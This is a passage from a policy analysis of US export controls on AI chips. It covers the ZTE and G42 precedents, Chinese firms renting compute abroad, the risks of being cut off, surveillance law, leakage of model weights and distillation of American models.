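BIS has been much stricter with a Chinese company before. ZTE, a telecom equipment maker, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American goods to Iran, and then broke the terms of its settlement. In April 2018, BIS cut it off from American parts, and ZTE soon had to stop most of its business. To regain access, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and accepted a BIS-chosen compliance team for ten years. Ferreira (2026) reports in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that in July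 2026 the United States cleared ZTE to buy H200s.

The 2018 settlement worked because ZTE needed a constant supply of American parts and could not replace them. It shows that a Chinese company will accept outside monitors when the alternative is ruin. The H200 buyers were in a much stronger position because until the remote-access rule they could rent better chips abroad.

### What G42 gave up

The UAE is not in Country Group D:5, but BIS has required a license for advanced chips sent there since October 2023, partly for fear that the chips would end up in China. G42, the country's main AI company, gave BIS particular reason to worry because it had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024, the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department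 to consider restricting exports to G42.

By then, G42 had begun to cut its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both China and the United States. Early in 2024, G42 said it had disposed of its Chinese investments, which had included shares in ByteDance. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm overseen by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the fund that had held them, so he may have kept a stake in Chinese technology.

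In April 2024, Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. According to Microsoft, the agreement covers security, export controls, customer checks and the responsible development of AI.

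The agreement is a contract that one company can enforce against the other. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells through it, which gives it a reason to overlook small breaches. However, its need for new export licenses gives it a reason to enforce the agreement, since a scandal at G42 could block its next shipment.

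### The Abu Dhabi data centers

By late 2025, Microsoft had computing power in the UAE equal to about 21,500 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, under licenses from the Biden administration. In September 2025, the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s by TPP, more than twice what either ByteDance or Tencent had received under H200 licenses by August 2026. Microsoft operates the chips itself and rents out their computing power.

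A much larger plan followed President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42 would build a campus with 5 gigawatts of power capacity, where American companies would run most of the computing. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE promised to tighten its rules against diversion and to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

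Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department had approved the first chip licenses under the plan, for American companies, only after the UAE committed to matching investments. In November, the department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a recent Blackwell model. The department said this approval came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

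OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts of the campus in 2026. G42's 35,000 chips, with about the computing power of 80,000 H100s, would use well under half of that electricity. The license only sets a maximum, so it doesn't establish how many of those chips had arrived by the end of 2026.

### Which UAE conditions can outsiders check?

An inspector can check for Huawei equipment by walking through a data center, and Microsoft's engineers see much of the network every day. It is harder to be sure that no Chinese equipment remains elsewhere in G42's business. Investments leave records, but a balance sheet that lists no Chinese holdings may prove little when holdings have been transferred between companies with the same chairman.

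Customer checks are easiest to verify at Microsoft's sites, because Washington can demand the company's contracts and usage records. For chips that G42 owns, Commerce depends on G42's reports unless it also has a right to inspect. BIS had already created a program with stronger checks for trusted foreign data centers in September 2024. Applicants had to disclose their customers and let American officials conduct on-site reviews. It is not public whether G42's license includes similar visits.

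Counting G42's chips would show whether any had been shipped to China, but not whether G42 had rented their use to a Chinese company, so the customer records matter as much as the count.

The promise about responsible AI is the hardest to check because the agreement's text is not public. G42 signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in February 2025 it published a policy for testing its most capable models. But neither is a published condition of its chip licenses, so there is no known safety test that G42 must pass to keep the chips.

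| | H200s for China | Microsoft's chips in the UAE | G42's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds them | Chinese companies | Microsoft | G42 |
| What the local side gave up | Customer details and freedom to share trained weights | Chinese equipment and investments | The same, plus Emirati money for American data centers |
| What the terms concern | Diversion, military use and supply for American customers | Diversion, security and a general promise of responsible AI | Security and reporting, with details unpublished |
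| Checks after delivery | None required | Microsoft's own records, which Washington can demand | Reports to Commerce |
| How Washington enforces the terms | It can refuse further licenses | It can order Microsoft to stop | It delayed licenses in 2025 and can refuse more |

### Why China is a different case

The UAE arrangement has gone better so far, in that Washington obtained real concessions and no regulator has announced a breach. This evidence is limited because the agreement is less than three years old, the largest deliveries are recent, and a well-hidden breach would look the same as compliance.

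G42 may have kept every promise, but its main concession was to give up Chinese suppliers and investments in return for American ones, a trade Alibaba cannot make. Alibaba could promise not to serve the Chinese military, but it would still be subject to Chinese law and need its government's approval for its imports.

The two governments also differed in whether they wanted the chips. The Emirati government sought them, helped negotiate the assurances and relies on the United States for much of its defense. If G42 cheated, that government would lose something it valued. The Chinese government was turning chips away, so a threat to withhold the next shipment of H200s would hardly have worried it.

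Some breaches are also harder to detect than others. In Abu Dhabi, Washington mainly fears that a chip, or time on it, will pass to someone from another country. That would leave traces, such as an empty rack or an unfamiliar tenant. With a Chinese buyer, Washington also fears military use of chips that stay where they were installed, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips.

The American operator is the most transferable part of the UAE arrangement, since a Chinese company could also rent computing power from Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. But the UAE obtained its chips partly by promising to keep Chinese users away from them, so Washington would have to relax the condition that made the arrangement acceptable.

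## Would an excluded state accept access that others can watch and cut off?

Chinese companies would probably accept such access for ordinary commercial work, and Beijing would probably tolerate it if it didn't have to endorse the terms. Neither would accept it for military or other sensitive work. These are inferences from past behavior, because Washington has never offered to rent China a large amount of computing power under American monitoring.

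Opponents in excluded states make four objections, which they often conflate: the supplier can cut off access, it can see the work, its laws apply to the user's companies even in other countries, and reliance on foreign chips delays a domestic industry. Each objection needs its own evidence and remedy. For example, a spare cluster at home would help a company that fears losing service, but it would not protect the company from spying.

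### The supplier can cut access

A company that builds its products around a foreign service may end up worse off than if it had never used the service, because the supplier's government can withdraw access. In April 2025 the US government suddenly required a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules. It did not accuse the buyers of breaking any terms. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary, Wang and Delach call the resulting halt in sales the clearest proof for Chinese skeptics that Washington can quickly withdraw what it grants.

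The H20 halt affected only new shipments, however, and chips already in China kept working. Cloud and software services are easier to cut off, as Russian companies found after the invasion of Ukraine. In March 2022 Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped taking new business in Russia but kept serving most existing customers. Two years later, European Union sanctions on business software led Microsoft to suspend more than 50 products for Russian companies.

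Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, is a closer parallel to a Chinese company renting in Malaysia, because India had no part in the sanctions. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither Indian nor American law required it to. Nayara said it had paid for its licenses in full and had lost access to its own data. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

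| Episode | What stopped | Notice | What the user kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, April 2025 | New shipments | None | Chips already delivered |
| Russia, March 2022 | New accounts and sales | Almost none | Most existing services |
| Russia, March 2024 | More than 50 Microsoft products | Three months from the EU's decision | Whatever it had moved elsewhere |
| Nayara, July 2025 | Email and other services | None, according to Nayara | Everything, once Microsoft reversed itself |

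Private suppliers have again gone further than the law since the remote-access rule, so a host and its tenant could obey every American rule and still lose their supply of chips. Rentals below the rule's threshold need no license for that use, but *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that some sellers of Nvidia chips now refuse to supply any cloud company that rents even part of its capacity to Chinese companies. Less than three weeks earlier, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a looser demand from Nvidia, that foreign cloud companies earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

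The risk of a cut-off is therefore real, but the damage depends on what the chips are used for. Suppose a lab is training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, and loses its rented cluster three-quarters of the way through. If it has saved a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere, it needs another 700,000 chip-hours. With 2,000 Huawei chips running at half the speed of the rented ones, it could finish in about a month if the software worked equally well. It probably wouldn't, given DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips, but the lab would keep the training it had already done. A chatbot company that lost its only machines would have to stop serving its users immediately.

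A cautious company would therefore rent foreign machines for training and serve its users from machines at home, roughly the split Beijing already encourages. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies steadily increased their training abroad after the H20 halt in April 2025. They did so even though a host can stop a rental more quickly than Washington can disable a chip in Shanghai.

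### The supplier can see the work

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, meaning hidden functions that could let an outsider track the chip or shut it down. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and demanded an explanation with evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, and its security chief argued a few days later that a built-in kill switch would help hackers.

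The regulator published no technical proof, and it acted about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, when a security scare would have helped Chinese chipmakers. This doesn't prove the charge false, because outsiders can't easily show that a chip with tens of billions of transistors has no hidden function. Wang and Delach report that the dispute was enough to deter the chip's use in critical infrastructure and military modeling. In August 2025 a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof of security.

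Nvidia is now openly making location checks compulsory for many foreign cloud companies, and Congress may require them on exported chips. Beijing's worry about tracking was therefore reasonable, whatever the truth about the H20.

A company that rents computing power has less reason to worry about secret circuits in the chips, because the host already controls the building and the network. Chinese developers accepted the host's control for some of their work. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held data for training a model on rented machines.

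Chinese law also limits what data companies can take abroad. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad "important data" or the personal data of more than a million people in a year. For sensitive personal data, such as medical records, the threshold is 10,000 people. A lab could train a chatbot in Malaysia on public web pages without much difficulty, but a hospital group would need approval to train a diagnostic model there on its patients' records.

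China's rules may get stricter. Chinese officials were considering limits on sending AI training data abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). In July they had not decided and were still asking Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies for their views. A broad limit would restrict Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power abroad, however attractive the American terms were.

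China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If BIS demanded training records from a lab's headquarters in Hangzhou, the lab might have to choose between breaking its American license and breaking Chinese law. Records that a Malaysian host makes itself, such as chip-hours and power readings, would avoid most of that conflict, so BIS would be more likely to receive them, though they would contain less information.

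### Foreign law reaches the user's companies

Some Chinese officials would object to American conditions even if the service were reliable and private, because they argue that Washington has no right to decide what a Malaysian company may sell to a Chinese one. On November 17, 2026, the day after the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

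Beijing's own conduct weakens this as an argument of principle, because China, like the United States, evidently uses this kind of power when it controls something others need. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, even from one foreign country to another. It suspended the rule a month later under the trade truce.

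A data center in Johor is also on Malaysian soil, so Malaysia has the stronger claim to decide who may use it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the American rules. He also said Malaysia had seen no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and would not accuse anyone without it. A week later, after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia told data centers not to host or serve them. That went further than the list, which mainly restricts the supply of American goods to the companies on it.

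Malaysia has strong financial reasons to cooperate. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centers and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of the total and Chinese investors for about 38 billion. Malaysia can't easily give up either group of investors, but it needs American chips to keep building AI data centers for anyone.

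Singapore has also avoided a dispute with the United States. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that its government does not condone companies that use their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Singapore then agreed with the United States to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (CNA, 2026). BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with further restrictions, so neither government's cooperation is entirely voluntary, but both would rather help run the controls than oppose them.

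Malaysia may want to do the monitoring itself. Four days before the Commerce Department announced its rule, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). A Chinese tenant might find Malaysian inspectors enforcing Malaysian law easier to accept than American ones, but Washington would then have to rely on the information Malaysia chose to share.

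Companies risk breaking one government's law by obeying the other. China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out foreign measures that discriminate against them. In August 2026 China put an American compliance-testing company on its countermeasure list and suspended some factory inspections by American certification bodies. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents these steps as a response to American curbs on goods such as cotton and drones. The steps had nothing to do with chips, but an American company asked to inspect Chinese tenants would consider the risk of similar retaliation.

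### Reliance delays a domestic industry

Huawei needs customers who report faults, write software for its chips and pay for the next generation, and each developer who stays with Nvidia leaves it with one fewer. Chinese officials have acted on this objection more than on the others. In late 2025 regulators barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, according to *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*, even though ByteDance had bought more of them that year than any other Chinese company.

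Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so software is the more serious concern for now. Wang and Delach found Chinese newspapers warning that Nvidia's CUDA system locks developers in, because the more programs they write for it, the more expensive it is to move them to Huawei's equivalent.

Switching to Huawei's chips also has drawbacks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations with practitioners at a major AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. They said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones and described the engineering time they spent adapting models to Huawei's hardware. The most advanced Chinese models still relied largely on Blackwell-class chips abroad.

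Beijing has considered a compromise that would tie each H200 order to a quota of domestic chips, according to Wang and Delach. The same idea could work for rentals. A company might have to buy one Huawei chip for every two Nvidia chips it rented, so Huawei would gain customers and developers could still use better machines. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for limiting foreign compute than for refusing it. It will get stronger if Huawei begins to make more chips than it can sell.

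### What Chinese writers disagree about

Wang and Delach divide Chinese commentary on the H200 into two camps. One favors buying the chips because a shortage of compute slows training and limits how widely companies can offer their models. The other opposes buying them because of concerns about dependence, security and the effect on Chinese chipmakers. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in December 2025 that a temporary loosening of export controls could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had created.

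The evidence for the "buy" camp is weaker than this division suggests. Wang and Delach rely on articles acknowledging that China lacks powerful chips, which is not quite the same as recommending American ones. A July 2025 interview in People's Daily said the chip then available to China couldn't meet the needs of the largest models, but also warned about CUDA. State newspapers also reveal little about what companies want in private. Still, the commentary shows that the question is open in China, and officials have not ruled out American chips altogether.

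### Why willing rental doesn't settle the question

Chinese companies were willing to depend on foreign chips. They rented them abroad for years and hurried to rent more when they expected Washington to stop them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, reports that on November 12, 2026, days before the new rule, a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in foreign capacity and smaller labs were considering similar steps.

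Beijing then complained when Washington restricted the rentals, which suggests it can tolerate foreign-controlled compute. It held back H200s at home while companies rented better chips abroad, perhaps because chips in Malaysia don't take up space in the Chinese data centers that officials have reserved for Huawei.

These rentals had no American conditions, though. They exposed some of the customers' work to a commercial host, which wanted their business and had no duty to report them to BIS. Monitored rental would expose the same work to a government that wants to slow China's AI companies down, so customers' willingness to accept these rentals is only weak evidence that they would accept monitored ones.

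The companies also chose what to send abroad, so their behavior is not evidence about the work they kept at home. Beijing never had to approve the rentals publicly. If a license required a Chinese company to submit to American checks, officials might forbid it to sign, even though they had ignored a private contract for the same machines.

However, companies now have worse alternatives to monitored access. Before November, a Chinese lab that rejected monitoring could rent from another host that didn't require it. Companies are therefore more likely to accept monitoring now than they were then, at least until Huawei catches up or American data centers rent to them without checks.

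Beijing may also be more flexible than its statements suggest. Two days after the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, Xi Jinping was in Shenzhen for talks with President Trump. Xi had met him at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Chinese officials seem able to denounce the rule without letting it disrupt the wider relationship, and they could take the same approach to companies that accept its terms.

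### Notice, and the right to take the model away

Some remedies have only been proposed, while others have worked in neighboring fields for years. The simplest remedy is advance notice. BIS gave existing hosts 90 days under the remote-access rule, and the EU gave about three months before its 2024 software ban in Russia.

How much notice a tenant needs before being cut off depends on what it has to save. A trillion-weight model fills about 1,000 gigabytes, but resuming an unfinished training run also requires the records used to calculate the next changes to the weights. A generous estimate for both is 10,000 gigabytes, which the tenant could copy in a little over two hours over a connection of 10 billion bits a second. A day's notice would therefore be enough to save the model, but a company moving a service with millions of users might need months.

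But the tenant's right to copy its work would weaken the licensor's best sanction. BIS can't require a host to withhold a model until it passes a safety test and also promise that the tenant may take everything when the deal collapses. The contract could allow copying when Washington ends the license for its own reasons but not when the tenant has broken the terms, though someone would have to decide which had happened.

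### Courts and arbitration

Microsoft and G42 chose arbitration in London for disputes under their Abu Dhabi agreement. A Chinese tenant could ask a host for the same, and an arbitrator could award the tenant money if the host cut off service without cause. But an arbitrator can't issue an American export license, and contracts usually excuse a supplier whose government forbids it to perform. Arbitration therefore works best against a supplier that cuts off service out of excessive caution when no law requires it to.

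Nayara got its service back by suing in its own country, where Microsoft does a lot of business. A Chinese lab would be less likely to regain access by suing a small Malaysian host in a Shenzhen court. China also cannot expect much help from international trade law. It challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization had no authority to judge matters of national security.

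### Joint keys and neutral hosts

Baker and colleagues' proposal for joint approval of enforcement could keep Washington from disabling chips without China's approval, but it could also let China block the penalty for a breach. It would protect the tenant only against commands sent to the chip. Without a Chinese signature, a host could still stop paying for electricity, and Nvidia could still refuse to send spare parts.

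Hosting the computers in a neutral country would ease some of the concern about spying. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the rooms protection similar to an embassy's. In a 2025 draft law, Saudi Arabia proposed letting foreign countries' laws govern certain data centers on its territory. A Chinese cluster with this protection would be safer from local searches, but American inspectors couldn't enter freely either, so BIS would have little reason to license it.

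A neutral host also cannot promise uninterrupted access to American chips if it needs Washington's permission to get them. Indonesia and Brazil reportedly helped to found China's new international AI organization in July 2026, so Beijing might trust them as hosts. But four months later, BIS put both on its list of five countries.

### Inspecting the design

China asked Nvidia for proof that the H20 had no backdoor, and inspecting the design is the obvious way to provide it. Britain tried something similar with Huawei's telecom equipment. From 2010, a center in Banbury, staffed by Huawei and overseen by British intelligence, examined the equipment for security flaws. By 2018 its oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because inspectors had trouble confirming that the software they read matched the software in the delivered products.

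In 2020, American export controls damaged the arrangement by restricting Huawei's chip supply. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement parts, and Britain banned Huawei from its 5G networks. Inspection can find accidental flaws and make deliberate ones riskier to plant, but it must continue for as long as the supplier keeps changing the product. It also cannot prevent the supplier from openly cutting off the service.

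### Duties that bind the supplier

In April 2025, when European governments feared that Washington might use American cloud companies against them, Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could continue the services if it lost. Less than three months later, it suspended Nayara's services in India, which the promise didn't cover. The promise binds only Microsoft, and Microsoft could still lose in an American court.

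A Chinese tenant would want a commitment from the US government, which is much harder to obtain. An administration can change an export rule at short notice, and Congress can override any promise the administration makes. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese participants in Shanghai were willing to cooperate on AI but doubted that the United States would honor an agreement.

Nuclear fuel provides a model that depends less on such promises. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, keeps a reserve of enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. Only countries that comply with inspections can buy it. A reserve cluster could similarly give a compliant Chinese tenant time to finish its work after a political cut-off. But chips age much faster than uranium, and someone would have to pay for them to sit idle or serve customers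 who could leave at short notice. Washington would also have to license the reserve in advance and let it operate during disputes in which US officials might want to shut it down.

Safety tests are easier to make reciprocal. Several people at the Shanghai conference volunteered support for an international standard for evaluating AI, modeled on nuclear inspection, and Graylin and colleagues favor a set of tests that both countries would recognize. If a license required a Chinese lab to test whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, American labs could agree to pass the same test. The leading American labs already run similar tests, so this would add little work, and Beijing could present the condition as a rule that applies to both countries.

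## What could leak, and to whom?

The model a renter trains on a rented cluster is the most valuable thing that can leave it, and it can leave in minutes. Renting also exposes the renter's work to the host, may bring a Chinese customer closer to American models, and gives the renter's engineers practice with large clusters. The evidence for these four leaks is uneven. Chinese companies have trained models on foreign machines for years, but no customer is publicly known to have stolen an American model through a shared data center.

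### The model that the renter takes home

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1 terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second link could send it in a little over 13 minutes. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) treated the risk of diversion as greater for weights than for chips, because anyone who has the file can immediately copy it and send it anywhere.

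Closing the account later does not recover the model, and the renter may no longer need the host by then. Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia chips for training but increasingly run the finished models on domestic chips, according to TechSpot.

What the renter keeps depends on the kind of access it had.

| Access | Who holds the weights | What the renter has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Whole machines, used for training | The renter | Every version of the model it has copied home |
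| A training service that allows downloads | The host and the renter | The finished model |
| A training service that keeps the weights | The host | The answers it collected from the model |
| Machines that only run the renter's own model | The renter, which already had a copy | The model, but fewer machines to serve users |
| An American company's model, used online | The American company | The answers it collected |

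*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS's older opinions on software similarly did not treat a foreigner's remote use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program or receive its code. A license could likewise let the renter use a trained model while the host keeps the model file.

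A host that rents out whole machines would struggle to enforce that condition, because the customer controls the software and can send the file at any time. Slowing the connection would not help much. A busy chatbot on 1,000 H100s might send out 1.2 million word fragments a second, which is 38 million bits a second at about 4 bytes each. A link just fast enough for that traffic could also carry a trillion-weight model out in about two and a half days. The host would have to check the content of the traffic, for example with the fingerprinting device that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

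On a managed training service, the customer supplies data and settings and the host's software trains the model, so the host can more easily keep the weights. But the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act may not cover such services. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that the bill's definition covers a company that rents machines to train a model but not the same company when it trains on a managed platform, and recommends a broader definition.

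A renter that never receives a model's weights can still keep some of the model's abilities by collecting the model's answers and training a smaller model on them at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related way around compute limits, in which a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model to sell. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, and the small models became much better at mathematics. At a generous 20,000 bytes each, these examples fill 16 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link carries in 13 seconds.

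### The control on weights that BIS repealed

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created an export control on model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. Sending these weights abroad would generally have required a license, and BIS would have presumed denial for every destination except 18 allied countries. The control also covered weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so Tencent could have needed a license to send a large enough model from Japan to Shenzhen.

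BIS also warned cloud companies in the United States that a foreign company could have its American subsidiary rent the chips, which would make the rental look domestic, and then pass the weights to the parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat a training run covered by the control as a "red flag" if the customer's parent was based outside the United States and the 18 allied countries. The cloud company should find out whether the weights would leave the country and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to. If the customer exported the weights illegally, the cloud company might have aided the violation.

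The control would have affected few Chinese models. Its threshold was 30 times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. BIS also exempted models with published weights, and many Chinese developers publish theirs. It reasoned that open models were then weaker than the best closed ones and that their benefits outweighed the risks. Closed models less capable than the best published one were exempt too. A developer could also train someone else's published model for another 2 × 10^25 operations, six times the amount used for DeepSeek-V3, and the result would still not be controlled.

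Companies did not have to comply with the rule until May 15, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced shortly before then that it would not enforce it. BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026 as part of the remote-access rule, and Morrison Foerster lists the control on model weights among the provisions removed. BIS had never enforced that control, but it was the only provision that treated the trained model as the export. The remote-access rule instead limits the computing available at foreign data centers, so a Chinese company that rents computing in Virginia faces neither that limit nor a control on weights.

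### What the host and its government can learn

The renter could also expose its secrets to the host, because its model weights, training data and code all pass through the host's machines. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at them, but Tan notes that they are technically able to.

The US government can also order American cloud companies to help it spy on foreigners. The main authority was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under it, a special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, and intelligence agencies choose targets without a separate order for each. Targets must be foreigners outside the United States. American intelligence officials estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

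The companies that must help include those offering computer storage and processing to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). In 2024 Congress added other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. The type of company that prompted the change is classified, but it is widely believed to be data centers for cloud computing, according to The Record.

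A Chinese engineer who logs in from Beijing to a cluster in Virginia could be a target under Section 702. The law concerns communications, so it clearly covers the engineer's emails, but less clearly covers a terabyte of model weights in storage. No public case shows the government using Section 702 to copy a customer's model.

The authority is also running out. Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but orders already in force last until they expire. The court reportedly approved the current year's surveillance in March 2026, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that after that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power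 or its agent, which would be easier for a state laboratory than for a private startup.

Congress may restore the old system first. In *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, Guariglia (2026) criticized a push to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill. As of November 18, lawmakers had not decided whether to include the Chip Security Act in the same bill.

Some analysts see this exposure as a reason to let Chinese companies rent computing power. Tan argues that access to American clouds might let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers can do. In comments on BIS's October 2023 rule, CSET listed the loss of this insight among the drawbacks of restricting cloud services. A host could learn what a developer's publications leave out, such as how many training runs failed, what data the developer used and when the next model would be ready.

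This benefit is hard to value. Tan calls it an open question and gives no example of an agency learning something important this way. Chinese companies know about the surveillance and can rent in third countries or keep their most sensitive work at home, so an American host would probably see only their least revealing work. The United States can spy on data centers in Malaysia by other means, but it can't use FISA to compel a purely Malaysian company to help.

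### Confidentiality for the renter, or intelligence for Washington

A customer can protect its training data and model weights with confidential computing, which encrypts them so that the host can't read them or hand them over. The host could still report the customer's name, chip-hours and network traffic. The same encryption hides much of what a license might require the host to check, such as whether the customer is really training a recommender system. Checking that without reading the code would require job-by-job attestation, which researchers are still developing.

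Washington therefore has to choose between two arguments for hosting, that it allows inspection and that it yields intelligence. To get Chinese companies to accept inspection, Washington should limit the checks to what the license requires and let the renter encrypt the rest, but intelligence agencies would then learn little. Gathering intelligence requires readable data, and renters who suspect that purpose will refuse the checks or send only unimportant work.

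In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the UN replaced the inspection agency later that year. A Chinese renter would have similar reason to suspect an inspector who answered to the US government. It would probably trust a check more if the results went to the host or another third party and BIS received only a pass or fail.

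### American models in the same building

Secrets could also pass from American developers to a Chinese tenant. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) worry about colocation, in which several companies keep their own servers in one building. More than 90% of public data centers work this way, and they hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company could train a model inches from a Chinese tenant's rack. Someone with regular access to the building could plant a listening device or swap a part for one that sends data elsewhere.

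Short-term contractors often replace the servers, and landlords rarely tell tenants who else shares their floor. Shah, a former Commerce Department official, and Feldman argue that tampering would be easiest abroad, where American oversight is weaker. The risk they describe is plausible, but they don't report that anyone has stolen a model this way.

That argument applies less to rented computing. A colocation tenant owns servers in the data center and may send people to maintain them, but a company that rents computing over a network doesn't need to enter the building. BIS could bar the renter's staff and contractors from the site as a condition of a license.

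A remote renter that shared machines with an American customer could still exploit faulty software. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia software that many cloud companies use to run customers' programs on AI chips. A customer could use a three-line file to take control of the host machine and reach other customers' data and models. Nvidia issued a fix, and Wiz did not report that anyone had used the flaw to steal a model. Large renters usually have whole machines to themselves, which removes most of this risk, but they may still share the network and the systems that manage the building.

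Support staff may also pass on methods that a customer would not have found alone. In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department that Nvidia's own records showed its engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently on H800s. Those chips were in China, so DeepSeek did not need to rent from an American host to get this help. A supplier's engineers can pass on methods under either a sale or a rental, but a license for a rental could limit the help they give.

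An employee, not a tenant, committed the best-documented theft of American data center secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing, for the benefit of China, confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to run its AI supercomputers. Checks on a cloud company's customers would not have stopped the theft. Lohn (2026), testifying to a commission that advises Congress on China, listed model weights, algorithms and practical knowledge of training among the things China may want to steal.

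### Distillation needs only a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. To distill an American model, a company needs an account with the developer or a reseller, but not the model's weights or a server in the same data center. Distillation would therefore continue even if BIS refused every Chinese request for American chips.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

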